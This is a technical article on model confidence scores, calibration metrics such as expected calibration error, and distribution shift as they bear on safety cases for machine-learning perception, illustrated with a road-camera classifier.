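# Model Confidence, Calibration and Distribution Shift in Safety Analysis

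## Confidence scores and the role they play in safety analysis

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that a machine-learning model attaches to an output, meant to express how likely the output is to be right. Image classifiers, diagnostic systems and robot controllers can all produce one. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes the goal as a model whose output amounts to "I don't know" when it cannot handle a request, and adds that most models in practical use lack this ability.

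Safety engineers are interested in a model's confidence score because they can use it in hazard analyses and safety cases. A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could reach a state that can cause harm (HAZOP, which works through a list of guidewords, is a common form). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If a classifier's errors reliably had low scores, an analyst could count on the rest of the system to catch them. If predictions with a score of 0.99 were wrong one time in a hundred, the analyst could use that error rate in a calculation. Test data can support either assumption, but only for conditions that resemble the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to fit and test a model and the data it receives in use.

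A vehicle with a forward camera might use a classifier to label the road ahead "clear" or "obstructed" in each image and give each label a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, the label is an accepted output and the vehicle acts on it, holding its speed for "clear" and braking for "obstructed". If the score is lower, the vehicle uses its fallback, which is to slow down whatever the label. The dangerous case is an obstructed road labeled "clear" with a score of 0.9 or more, because nothing in this system then slows the vehicle.

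### From raw outputs to a score

The last layer of a neural-network classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose an image yields logits of 3.1 for "clear" and 0.9 for "obstructed". Their exponentials are about 22.2 and 2.5, so their shares of the sum are 0.90 and 0.10. The classifier picks the class with the larger share, and that share is the confidence score.

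There is a good reason to read the share as a probability. Engineers usually train such networks by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. The expected penalty is lowest exactly when the outputs equal the true class probabilities, a standard result that *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates. With a finite training set, however, a large network that already classifies nearly every training image correctly can still lower the penalty by pushing its probabilities closer to 1, even if its accuracy on new images does not improve. Guo and colleagues suggest that this explains the inflated scores they measured, but they do not claim to have shown the cause.

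### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and observed accuracy. Say the camera classifier gives ten images a score of 0.9. If nine of the ten labels are right, score and accuracy agree. If only six are right, the classifier is overconfident on those images; had it scored them at 0.6 and labelled nine correctly, it would be underconfident. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

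$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The same condition works outside classification: *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies it to robots, which should complete the task in 80% of the trials for which they report 80% confidence.

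Calibration is a property of groups of outputs, since a single label is either right or wrong. Small groups are weak evidence of it, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier would get eight or fewer right in about a quarter of batches of ten outputs with a confidence of 0.9. The probability in the definition is also taken over a particular population of inputs and labels, so a classifier is calibrated only relative to that population, such as daytime motorway images or whatever else the engineers sampled.

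A reliability diagram shows how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The engineer sorts test outputs into bins by confidence, calculates the share of correct labels in each bin, and plots that share against the confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every bar reaches the diagonal. Bars fall below the diagonal where the model is overconfident and rise above it where the model is underconfident. Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. For LeNet, an old five-layer design, the bars roughly followed the diagonal. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The diagram doesn't show how many outputs each bin holds, so a bar far from the diagonal may represent only a few images. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as one number,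 the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size.

### Temperature scaling

The usual repair is very simple. Temperature scaling, which *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls arguably the most common calibration method, divides all logits by one constant $T > 0$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

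Engineers choose $T$ on a calibration set, labelled data held back from training, usually by minimising the same log-likelihood penalty. A $T$ above 1 brings the shares closer together, and they approach $1/K$ as $T$ grows; a $T$ below 1 moves the largest share towards 1. With $T = 2$, the camera's logits of 3.1 and 0.9 become 1.55 and 0.45, and the score drops from 0.90 to 0.75. Dividing both logits by the same positive number cannot change which is larger, so the label is still "clear" and accuracy is unchanged.

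On the 110-layer ResNet, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, with a fit that takes a fraction of a second. This helps a safety design less than those figures suggest, because in a two-class problem like the camera's, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the images by confidence. With $T = 2$, a threshold of 0.9 on the new scores accepts the same images as a threshold of about 0.988 on the old ones. The method makes the scores better calibrated, but it doesn't improve ranking, which is how well the scores separate right outputs from wrong ones.

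Correcting a model's confidence scores sometimes means raising them. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image models such as ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT tend to be underconfident on images like those they were trained on. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 by raising its scores. An analyst who has read only the 2017 results would wrongly expect these models to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues also state that every method they test requires the calibration data and the later data to come from the same distribution.

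### Four ways the data can change

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same as before, as when a vehicle moves to a district where roadworks block every tenth street. In concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of chest X-ray patterns that might have counted as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Inputs can also be unlike anything in the training data, as when a car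 developed for Europe encounters a Chinese traffic sign.

Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class, while the medical survey uses the term only for changes in class proportions. Real changes also tend to combine several kinds of shift. Nightfall, for example, darkens the camera's images and probably alters how often the road is obstructed. A blurred lens or a worn sensor mounting that vibrates can also shift the inputs, even if the outside world stays the same.

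### What a safety design does with the score

The camera vehicle uses confidence in the simplest way, by slowing down when the score falls below a threshold. This mainly requires good ranking, meaning that wrong labels tend to get lower scores than correct ones. If wrong labels mostly fall below the threshold, the vehicle slows when it should, and it matters little whether labels scored 0.9 are correct 90% or 84% of the time.

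Sensor fusion places stricter requirements on confidence scores because it combines their numerical values. Suppose a camera reports "clear" with confidence 0.9 and a radar reports "obstructed" with confidence 0.8. If the two err independently and clear and obstructed roads are equally common, the odds that the road is clear are 9 to 1 from the camera and 1 to 4 from the radar. Multiplying these gives 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.69. But if the camera is right only 70% of the time when it reports 0.9, the correct probability is 0.37, so its overconfidence has changed the combined result from "obstructed" to "clear".

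A third use of confidence scores is to alert people to cases that need their judgment. Guo and colleagues suggest that a diagnostic network should pass control to doctors when its confidence is low, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) lists deferring uncertain cases to human experts as one purpose of uncertainty estimates. Under this arrangement, experts review the uncertain cases but do not see the model's confident errors.

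Estimating failure rates is the most demanding use of confidence scores. If the scores are calibrated, the expected number of wrong labels among accepted outputs is the sum of 1 minus each score. For example, 100,000 accepted outputs with an average score of 0.999 should contain about 100 wrong labels. If their true accuracy is 0.99, they contain 1,000. A gap of less than one percentage point, which is hardly visible on a reliability diagram, therefore makes the estimate ten times too low.

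### Unreliable confidence as a safety concern of its own

In January 2020, four Bosch engineers listed nine safety concerns about using deep learning in driving perception, including unrepresentative data, poor labels and brittleness under small changes to the input. The fifth concern in their paper, *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt et al., 2020), is "unreliable confidence information" (SC-5).

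Willers and colleagues treat unreliable confidence as a safety concern separate from poor accuracy. They reason that a network will always meet inputs it cannot classify well, whether because similar examples were missing from training or because the image itself is ambiguous, for instance through motion blur. Safety engineering has established responses for a component that signals its own unreliability, such as giving more weight to a parallel source of information, starting an emergency manoeuvre or handing over to the driver, but they all require that signal. Willers and colleagues concede that better confidence may not improve the perception task itself, but they call it "a vital enabler of a safety argument". They also warn against using the highest softmax value as the signal. They cite the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues had measured and a proof that networks built from rectified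 linear units, a very common type of artificial neuron, can give arbitrarily high probabilities to inputs far from the training data.

Willers and colleagues' table of safety concerns and remedies lists reliable confidence as a remedy for five of the nine concerns, including shift over time and rare critical situations. This creates a risk they do not spell out. If the confidence scores are wrong, as is likely under distribution shift, a safety case that relies on them for those concerns loses several supports at once. Willers and colleagues consider it an open question how to tell whether a confidence measure is reliable enough for driving. They mention two proposed metrics, expected calibration error (ECE) and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any single bin, but object that both depend heavily on how many bins the engineer chooses.

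*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a revision by a partly overlapping group, expands the nine concerns to fourteen. It renames SC-5 "uncertainty quantification challenges", which reflects a less hopeful view. The 2020 text treats unreliable confidence largely as a defect that calibration or a better estimation method could fix. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish uncertainty in the data from uncertainty due to the model's limited knowledge, and note that each needs its own method. They hold that some uncertainty may be impossible to quantify at the level of the model or even of the system. They also point out that a neural network's uncertainty estimate is itself a prediction, and can fail on new data for the same reasons as the label.

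Abrecht and colleagues also have a more basic objection to softmax than miscalibration, which is that it assumes one of a fixed set of classes is correct, because the shares for those classes must add up to 1. On the road, sometimes none of the classes is correct. The larger of the camera's two shares can never fall below 0.5, even when the lens is covered in mud and the image shows no road. Abrecht and colleagues write about networks that label every pixel or locate objects, and they exclude classifiers that give each image a single label. Their argument still applies to the camera because it depends only on the fixed list of classes.

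In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) show how to get from a listed concern to evidence, using the example of a driverless regional train whose camera software finds the track. They break each concern into goals and each goal into requirements that a test or review can show to be met or unmet, such as a minimum performance under every weather and lighting condition in the specification. Their worked example covers labels, synthetic data and robustness but not confidence, so someone would still have to write the requirements for confidence.

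### What uncertainty estimates are supposed to do for safety

Papers on uncertainty estimation commonly cite safety as their motivation but don't discuss it further. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, presented in March 2020 at DATE, a European conference on design automation, Aravantinos and Schlicht quoted three such papers and asked how, concretely, the estimates should support safety engineering. They first pointed out that safety is a property of the whole vehicle and that no technique can make a neural network safe on its own.

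They argue that an uncertainty estimate within the vehicle fits best as a run-time safety mechanism, the kind engineers use to detect hardware faults during operation. It could also serve as a voter between components that disagree. To build a fault detector, engineers list the faults that matter, in terms as specific as "pedestrian mistaken for a car", design a way to detect each one, and decide how the system reacts. For the camera, "obstructed road labelled clear" and "clear road labelled obstructed" would be separate entries, since the first can cause a collision and the second mostly causes delay.

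Software normally fails systematically, with the same input always giving the same error, and engineers are expected to fix such errors rather than monitor for them. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that neural networks behave in part like failing hardware, because shifting a pedestrian slightly in the image may change the output unpredictably. The analogy is useful but loose, since successive video frames are much alike and the camera's errors may therefore affect several frames in a row. Willers and colleagues observe that object tracking can make up for one missed frame far more easily than for several consecutive ones.

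Aravantinos and Schlicht conclude from the comparison with fault detectors that only the score's side of the threshold matters for safety, not its exact value, because a fault is either present or absent. Engineers can then measure the share of faults that the threshold catches, which the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 calls diagnostic coverage, instead of asking what a score of 0.9 means. Aravantinos and Schlicht consider this the most promising direction.

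The proposal is persuasive for a threshold with a fallback, and it lets the analyst avoid a difficult question. It doesn't work for a fusion algorithm or a failure-rate calculation that takes the score itself as an input. Diagnostic coverage, like calibration, is also measured on a test set. Suppose that in daytime tests the camera classifier labels 200 obstructed roads clear, and 170 of those errors score below the threshold, a coverage of 85%. At night the classifier may make more such errors and give them higher scores, and the daytime figure would not reflect either change.

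## Stating exactly what the analysis assumes about the score

*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives the example of a doctor who requires a program not to outline the organs in a CT scan "unless you are 99.5% certain about it". An engineer could implement this by withholding every output that scores below 0.995. The doctor presumably wants at most one in 200 of the displayed outlines to be wrong, and the threshold achieves this only if outputs with such scores are right at least 99.5% of the time. Writing "the model is calibrated" in the safety case doesn't state this assumption precisely, because researchers use the phrase for several claims of different strength.

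### What "calibrated" can mean

In the table, $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ is the true label and $\hat{P}$ is the confidence. The classifier gives class $k$ the share $p_k$, and $\mathbf{p}$ is the list of all the shares. $S$ is a condition, such as night, that the input $X$ may fall under.

| Claim | In symbols | For the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | $P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p$ | Of all labels scored 0.9, 90% are right |
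| Top-label calibration | $P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p, \hat{Y}=k)=p$ for each $k$ | Of "clear" labels scored 0.9, 90% are right, and likewise for "obstructed" |
| Class-wise calibration | $P(Y=k \mid p_k=q)=q$ for each $k$ | Of images with a share of 0.1 for "obstructed", 10% show an obstructed road |
| Calibration of the whole vector | $P(Y=k \mid \mathbf{p}=\mathbf{q})=q_k$ for each $k$ | Among images with identical shares, each class occurs as often as its share |
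| Calibration within conditions | $P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p, X \in S)=p$ for each listed $S$ | Of labels scored 0.9 at night, 90% are right, and likewise by day |

Most papers that call a neural network calibrated mean confidence calibration, the definition that Guo and colleagues made popular. It pools all labels, which Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, consider a serious fault. Suppose the camera classifier gives 1,000 images a score of 0.9. It labels 500 of them "clear" and gets 420 right, and it labels the other 500 "obstructed" and gets 480 right. In total, 900 of the 1,000 labels are right, which matches the score. But 16% of the "clear" labels are wrong, and a "clear" label lets the vehicle keep its speed.

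Gupta and Ramdas found the same pattern in a real network, a ResNet-50 sorting small photographs into ten classes. Among outputs with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence and accuracy nearly agreed. But among these outputs, the network was right about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% of the time when it predicted another. Across four network designs, the calibration error was often two to three times as large when they measured it separately for each predicted label. They propose top-label calibration, which takes the predicted label into account as well as the score. Other papers use the same name for the version that pools all labels, so a safety case should include the formula as well as the name.

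With two classes, top-label, class-wise and whole-vector calibration are equivalent, since the share of one class determines the share of the other. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) states that pooled confidence calibration is also equivalent to them in this case, but the 1,000 camera images are a counterexample.

With three or more classes, confidence calibration, class-wise calibration and whole-vector calibration are three different claims. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a classifier that chooses between "no creature", "person" and "animal". Shares of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 give the same confidence as shares of 0.9, 0 and 0.1, though a vehicle may need to react differently to a possible person than to a possible animal. They also construct a three-class model that passes the confidence and class-wise tests but is not calibrated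 for the whole vector. When it reports shares of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the classes occur with frequencies of 0, 0.7 and 0.3. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) ranks whole-vector calibration as the strongest notion and confidence calibration as the weakest. Whole-vector calibration is seldom practical, and Gupta and Ramdas call it infeasible to achieve or verify with even four or five classes.

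### A calibrated model that fails at night

Suppose the camera classifier gives every output a score of 0.95. Of its inputs, 90% are daytime images, on which its accuracy is 0.99, and 10% are night images, on which its accuracy is 0.59. Overall accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.59 = 0.95,$$

so the model has perfect confidence calibration. Yet 41% of its night labels are wrong. In 10,000 outputs there are 90 errors by day and 410 at night. A threshold of 0.9 accepts all of them, and no other threshold does better than accept everything or reject everything.

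Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this problem under the name of grouping loss, the loss that arises when inputs with the same score have different probabilities of being right. Let $Z$ be 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, let $C$ be the accuracy of all outputs with a given score, and let $Q$ be the probability that the label is right for the particular input. The average squared error of the confidence then splits into three parts:

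$$E[(\hat{P}-Z)^2] = \underbrace{E[(\hat{P}-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{E[(Q-Z)^2]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

If accuracy is uniform within day and within night, the calibration term in the example is zero and the grouping term is $0.9 \times 0.04^2 + 0.1 \times 0.36^2 = 0.0144$, which means a typical error of 0.12 in the score. Nobody can observe $Q$ for a single image, but engineers can split same-score outputs into regions and compare their accuracies. This gives a lower limit on the grouping loss because it misses differences within each region. Perez-Lebel and colleagues detected grouping loss in widely used vision and language networks, notably under distribution shift.

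The direct remedy is to require calibration within each condition. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea, called multicalibration, as a way to prevent discrimination. If a lender gave every member of a community the community's average probability of repaying a loan, the predictions would be calibrated for the community but unfair to its creditworthy members. Multicalibration requires calibration, within a small tolerance, for every group in a specified collection. The groups may overlap, so an analyst could list night, rain and rainy nights. Requiring calibration for every possible group would amount to requiring perfect predictions, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the collection to reasonably large groups that a bounded computation can identify from the input data. They prove that an algorithm can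 learn such a predictor from labelled samples.

If the camera classifier were calibrated both by day and at night, it could score its daytime labels 0.99 and its night labels 0.59. The 0.9 threshold would then send every night image to the fallback. This protection covers only conditions that someone has listed and that the vehicle can detect from its data.

### Calibration against ranking

A model's scores can be calibrated and still carry no information about the input. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that a classifier which ignores its input and always reports the overall class frequencies is calibrated, even across the full vector of class probabilities. If 5% of road images show an obstruction, this classifier labels every image "clear" with a score of 0.95. It misses every obstruction, so a vehicle relying on it never slows for one.

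The opposite case is a model that scores every right label 0.60 and every wrong label 0.55. If 95% of its labels are right, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.41, so the model is badly calibrated. But a threshold of 0.58 accepts every right label and rejects every wrong one. The danger is that an engineer reuses a threshold of 0.9 from another design, which would reject every label and make the vehicle crawl everywhere.

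Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure ranking by comparing a model with an ideal one that accepts every correctly labelled input before any incorrectly labelled one. With an overall accuracy of 0.95, the ideal model could accept 90% of inputs and make no errors. The day and night classifier gives every input the same score, so it could only choose that 90% at random, and its accuracy on the accepted inputs would stay at 0.95. Refusing night images instead would raise it to 0.99.

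Rabanser and Papernot show that rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves this gap unchanged. Temperature scaling can reorder outputs slightly when there are more than two classes, but in their tests of three network designs on CIFAR-100, it improved ECE and barely changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changes which outputs rank highest. Some calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all scores in a range with one value, which erases the order within that range.

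ECE can also be a poor guide to the error rate above a confidence threshold when one model is tested on different tasks. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) reports a non-generative model's results on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and hazardous biology. ECE was 0.033 for cybersecurity and 0.036 for biology, but among answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, 7.5% were wrong in cybersecurity and 3.9% in biology. An analyst who compared only the ECEs would have judged cybersecurity the slightly safer task.

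### The bound that a threshold needs

A design that acts on outputs above a threshold $t$ needs a limit on errors among accepted outputs, in each condition $S$ where it operates:

$$P(\hat{Y} \neq Y \mid \hat{P} \ge t,\; X \in S) \le e$$

The bound is one-sided because fewer errors than it allows do no harm. Confidence calibration implies a weak version of it. If a model is calibrated over some population, the accuracy of its accepted outputs equals their average score, which is at least $t$, so the error probability is at most $1-t$. With a threshold of 0.9, up to one accepted label in ten can be wrong, which is far too many for use on the road. A model can also satisfy the bound without being calibrated. For example, a model that scores every label 0.9 and is right 99.9% of the time satisfies the bound with $e = 0.001$ but is underconfident.

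Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose a confidence threshold that meets a target error rate. Their procedure sorts labelled images by confidence, tries successive thresholds, and uses the errors among the images each threshold accepts to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. On CIFAR-10, with a target of 1%, the chosen threshold accepted 78.6% of fresh test images, of which 0.92% were misclassified. The procedure uses the scores only for ranking. Its guarantee requires later images to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Even then, the guarantee can fail with a small probability $\delta$, here 0.001, because the labelled sample might be unrepresentative by chance.

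*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) studies the same bound without the condition $S$. "Non-monotonic" refers to the fact that accuracy among accepted outputs need not rise with the threshold, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) also notes. An engineer who raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 for extra safety must therefore check $e$ again, with enough labelled images above 0.95.

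Leaving out $S$ brings back the day and night problem. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that rejecting low-confidence outputs generally raises average accuracy but can widen the differences in accuracy between groups. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes one way to build conditions into the estimate, called an uncertainty wrapper. The wrapper treats the network as a black box and uses a separate decision tree to sort inputs by factors such as rain or a dirty lens. For each cluster, it calculates an upper limit on the error probability at a chosen level of statistical confidence. A wrapper that split day from night would reveal the 41% error rate. The wrapper's weakness is that its estimate can change sharply at a boundary between clusters, for example when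 a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away.

The bound should also name the error that matters. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, tie uncertainty to one dangerous failure mode. In their example a following vehicle estimates the road friction available to the vehicle ahead, and only an estimate that is too low is dangerous, because the follower then underestimates how hard the leader can brake and stays too close. For the camera, the dangerous error is "clear" on an obstructed road:

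$$P(Y = \text{obstructed} \mid \hat{Y} = \text{clear},\; \hat{P} \ge t,\; X \in S) \le e$$

Even this bound is easy to satisfy when obstructions are rare. If one image in 1,000 shows an obstruction, a classifier that always reports "clear" with a score of 0.999 meets the bound with $e = 0.001$ but detects no obstructions. The analyst therefore also needs to limit the share of obstructed roads that the classifier labels "clear" with a score of at least $t$.

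### Burton's safety contract

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, offers a form in which to write such requirements. His safety contract is

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M_S(i)),$$

meaning that for every input $i$ that satisfies the assumptions $A$, the output $M_S(i)$ of the machine-learning system must satisfy the guarantees $G$. The assumptions might limit the camera to dry roads and a clean lens. Since nobody can prove the contract for every possible image, Burton replaces it with an acceptance criterion. Weighted by how often each input occurs in the operating domain, the probability that $G$ holds, given $A$, must reach a value $AC$:

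$$P(G \mid A) \ge AC$$

Burton lists "prediction certainty" among the properties that guarantees may cover. His example is that approximately 80% of all objects detected with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct detections. This is confidence calibration at one score, pooled over the operating domain. If the detector's only label is "pedestrian", it is also top-label calibration. The example sets no limit for any particular condition and does not cover objects that the detector misses. The day and night classifier would satisfy the same requirement at a score of 0.95.

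The requirement also doesn't fit the contract. $G$ must be true or false for each input, whereas "right 80% of the time" describes a group of inputs. The guarantee "the label is right or its score is below $t$" does fit. The acceptance criterion then limits the share of all inputs that the system both gets wrong and accepts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls this share the remaining error rate, and the share that is right and accepted the remaining accuracy rate. Burton's own table of failure causes lists these two rates as the metrics for unreliable confidence. The analyst divides the remaining error rate by the share of inputs accepted to get $e$. A remaining error rate of 0.1% means one error in 1,000 accepted outputs if the system accepts every input, but one in 100 if it accepts a tenth of them.

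With this guarantee and a threshold of 0.9, the day and night classifier has a failure rate of 0.05, so it would pass an acceptance value of 0.95. Separate contracts would give failure rates of 0.01 for day and 0.41 for night. Burton mentions an equal distribution of errors across input classes as a possible further requirement, which would expose this difference if the analyst treated lighting as a class. He also warns that the true distribution of inputs is never fully known. In practice, he substitutes the measured failure rate, which counts every test input equally, so a test set with equal numbers of day and night images would give 0.21 for the same classifier.

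Burton's calibration example is therefore too weak for a threshold design. It is also too weak for sensor fusion, which uses each score's numerical value and so needs calibration by label and within each condition.

### Uncertainty as a requirement on perception

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) starts from the driving situation instead of the model and treats perception as a form of measurement. Engineers usually report an uncertainty with a physical measurement because they cannot know the true value or their exact error. The paper proposes doing the same for perceived facts such as "a pedestrian is standing still". Hazard analysis would determine which facts the vehicle must establish and how much uncertainty is tolerable in each situation. For example, uncertainty about large potholes needs a bound for safety,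 while minor roughness matters only for comfort. A full specification would also state detection range and timing.

Their proposal is a position paper without experiments, but it supports writing a separate bound for each condition. It also shows how much a confidence score leaves out. Czarnecki and Salay identify seven sources of perceptual uncertainty:

- an ambiguous definition of the thing to be perceived
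- gaps in the situations that developers trained and tested on
- scenes that hide information, for instance through occlusion
- sensor limits
- labelling errors
- uncertainty about what the model has learned
- differences between development and operation

They suggest using confidence measures to check at run time what the model has learned, and using separate novelty detection for inputs unlike the training data. If the people who labelled the test images disagreed about whether a cyclist at the kerb obstructs the road, calibration against their labels would not resolve the question.

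A bound on wrong labels is not a bound on crashes. *The missing link* (2021) builds a safety case on the probability that a vehicle crashes because one component misperceives something, assuming that all other components work as designed. This probability can be much lower than the error rate because many misperceptions are harmless. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes work by Salay and colleagues that uses perception confidence as a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle's control action is safe. An overconfident score would make that bound too high. If the camera's "clear" label with a score of 0.95 is right only 59% of the time at night, an analyst who enters 0.95 understates the chance of a wrong label by a factor of about eight.

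## Measuring calibration, and what expected calibration error hides

Most papers that evaluate a model's confidence report expected calibration error (ECE), and an analyst often receives no other evidence of calibration. To calculate it, an engineer sorts $N$ test outputs by confidence into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

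where $|B_m|$ is the number of outputs in a bin, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average score.

Suppose two versions of the camera classifier each label 10,000 test images. Model A gives 9,000 images a score of 0.99 and gets 99% of them right. It gives the other 1,000 a score of 0.90 and gets only 60% right. Model B gives every image a score of 0.95 and gets 98% right. If the bins keep 0.90 and 0.99 apart,

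$$\text{ECE}_A = 0.9 \times |0.99-0.99| + 0.1 \times |0.60-0.90| = 0.03,$$

$$\text{ECE}_B = 1 \times |0.98-0.95| = 0.03.$$

With a threshold of 0.9, the vehicle acts on every label from either model. An analyst who adds up 1 minus each score would expect 190 wrong labels from Model A, which produces 490, and 500 from Model B, which produces 200. Only Model A is dangerously overconfident. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would send Model A's 1,000 doubtful images to the fallback and leave an error rate of 1% on the rest, half that of Model B, but an analyst couldn't learn this from an ECE of 0.03.

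### What the average leaves out

The two models get the same ECE because the formula takes the absolute value of each gap, which removes its sign. Adding up the overconfident and underconfident gaps separately shows the difference. Model A has 0.03 of overconfidence and no underconfidence, and Model B has the reverse. This works better than dropping the absolute value, which would make the weighted gaps add up to overall accuracy minus average confidence, whatever bins the engineer chooses. Overconfidence at one score would then cancel underconfidence at another.

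The formula also weights each gap by the number of outputs in the bin. If Model A gave a score of 0.90 to 100 images instead of 1,000, and still got 60% of them right, its ECE would be 0.003. Each of those labels would be just as unreliable as before, and the 100 images might be all the ones with low sun. Maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, would stay at 0.30. But a bin with very few outputs can show a huge gap by chance. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Sumler, Devlin and colleagues, 2025) reports a maximum calibration error of 0.94 for a small network that predicts people's income, which was not statistically significant because the threshold was 0.9996.

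A gap of a given size between confidence and accuracy has the same effect on ECE at every score, but its effect on safety differs greatly. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) compares a gap of 0.05 at a confidence of 0.55 with the same gap at 0.95. If the model is overconfident in both cases, its error rate at 0.55 is 50% instead of 45%, but at 0.95 it is 10% instead of 5%, twice what the score implies.

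Gaps between confidence and accuracy can also cancel inside a single bin. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) construct a model with 450 outputs at 0.52 confidence, all wrong, and 550 at 0.58, all correct. In a bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the average confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so ECE is 0.003. Splitting the bin at 0.55 raises ECE to 0.465.

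That example is extreme, but the choice of bins matters for real networks too. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, calculated binned calibration errors for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, using between 8 and 1,024 bins. Over the whole collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the results were fairly stable. For each of the five individual classes they examined, with about 1,300 images per class, the results varied enormously with the number of bins. A safety case for one operating condition will often rely on about that many images. They point out that an analyst can fudge the result, deliberately or not, by choosing the number of bins.

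Engineers usually calculate ECE from the predicted label's score alone. With many classes, this ignores the probabilities of every other label, and Nixon and colleagues object that a physician may care about the second or third most likely disease. In the earlier camera example, where "clear" labels scored 0.9 were right 84% of the time and an equal number of "obstructed" labels scored 0.9 were right 96% of the time, this method gives an ECE of zero. Sumler and colleagues use the other common convention for two classes, also called ECE in papers, which compares the probability of one fixed class with how often that class occurs. By that method the same images have an ECE of 0.06, because 16% of those given a 0.1 probability of "obstructed" were obstructed, as were 96% of those given a 0.9 probability.

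ECE also doesn't measure ranking, so a classifier that labels every road "clear" with the same score can have an ECE of zero.

### Small samples make good models look bad

Sampling noise pushes ECE upwards. Take a bin of 100 outputs with a score of 0.9 from a perfectly calibrated model. The number of right labels varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 3, so the bin's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.03 and its average distance from 0.9 is about

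$$0.03 \times \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.024.$$

Because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, shortfalls and excesses don't cancel, and the average over ten such bins is still about 0.024. A model with a measured ECE of 0.024 on 1,000 images may therefore be perfectly calibrated. With 10,000 outputs per bin, the expected gap drops to 0.0024.

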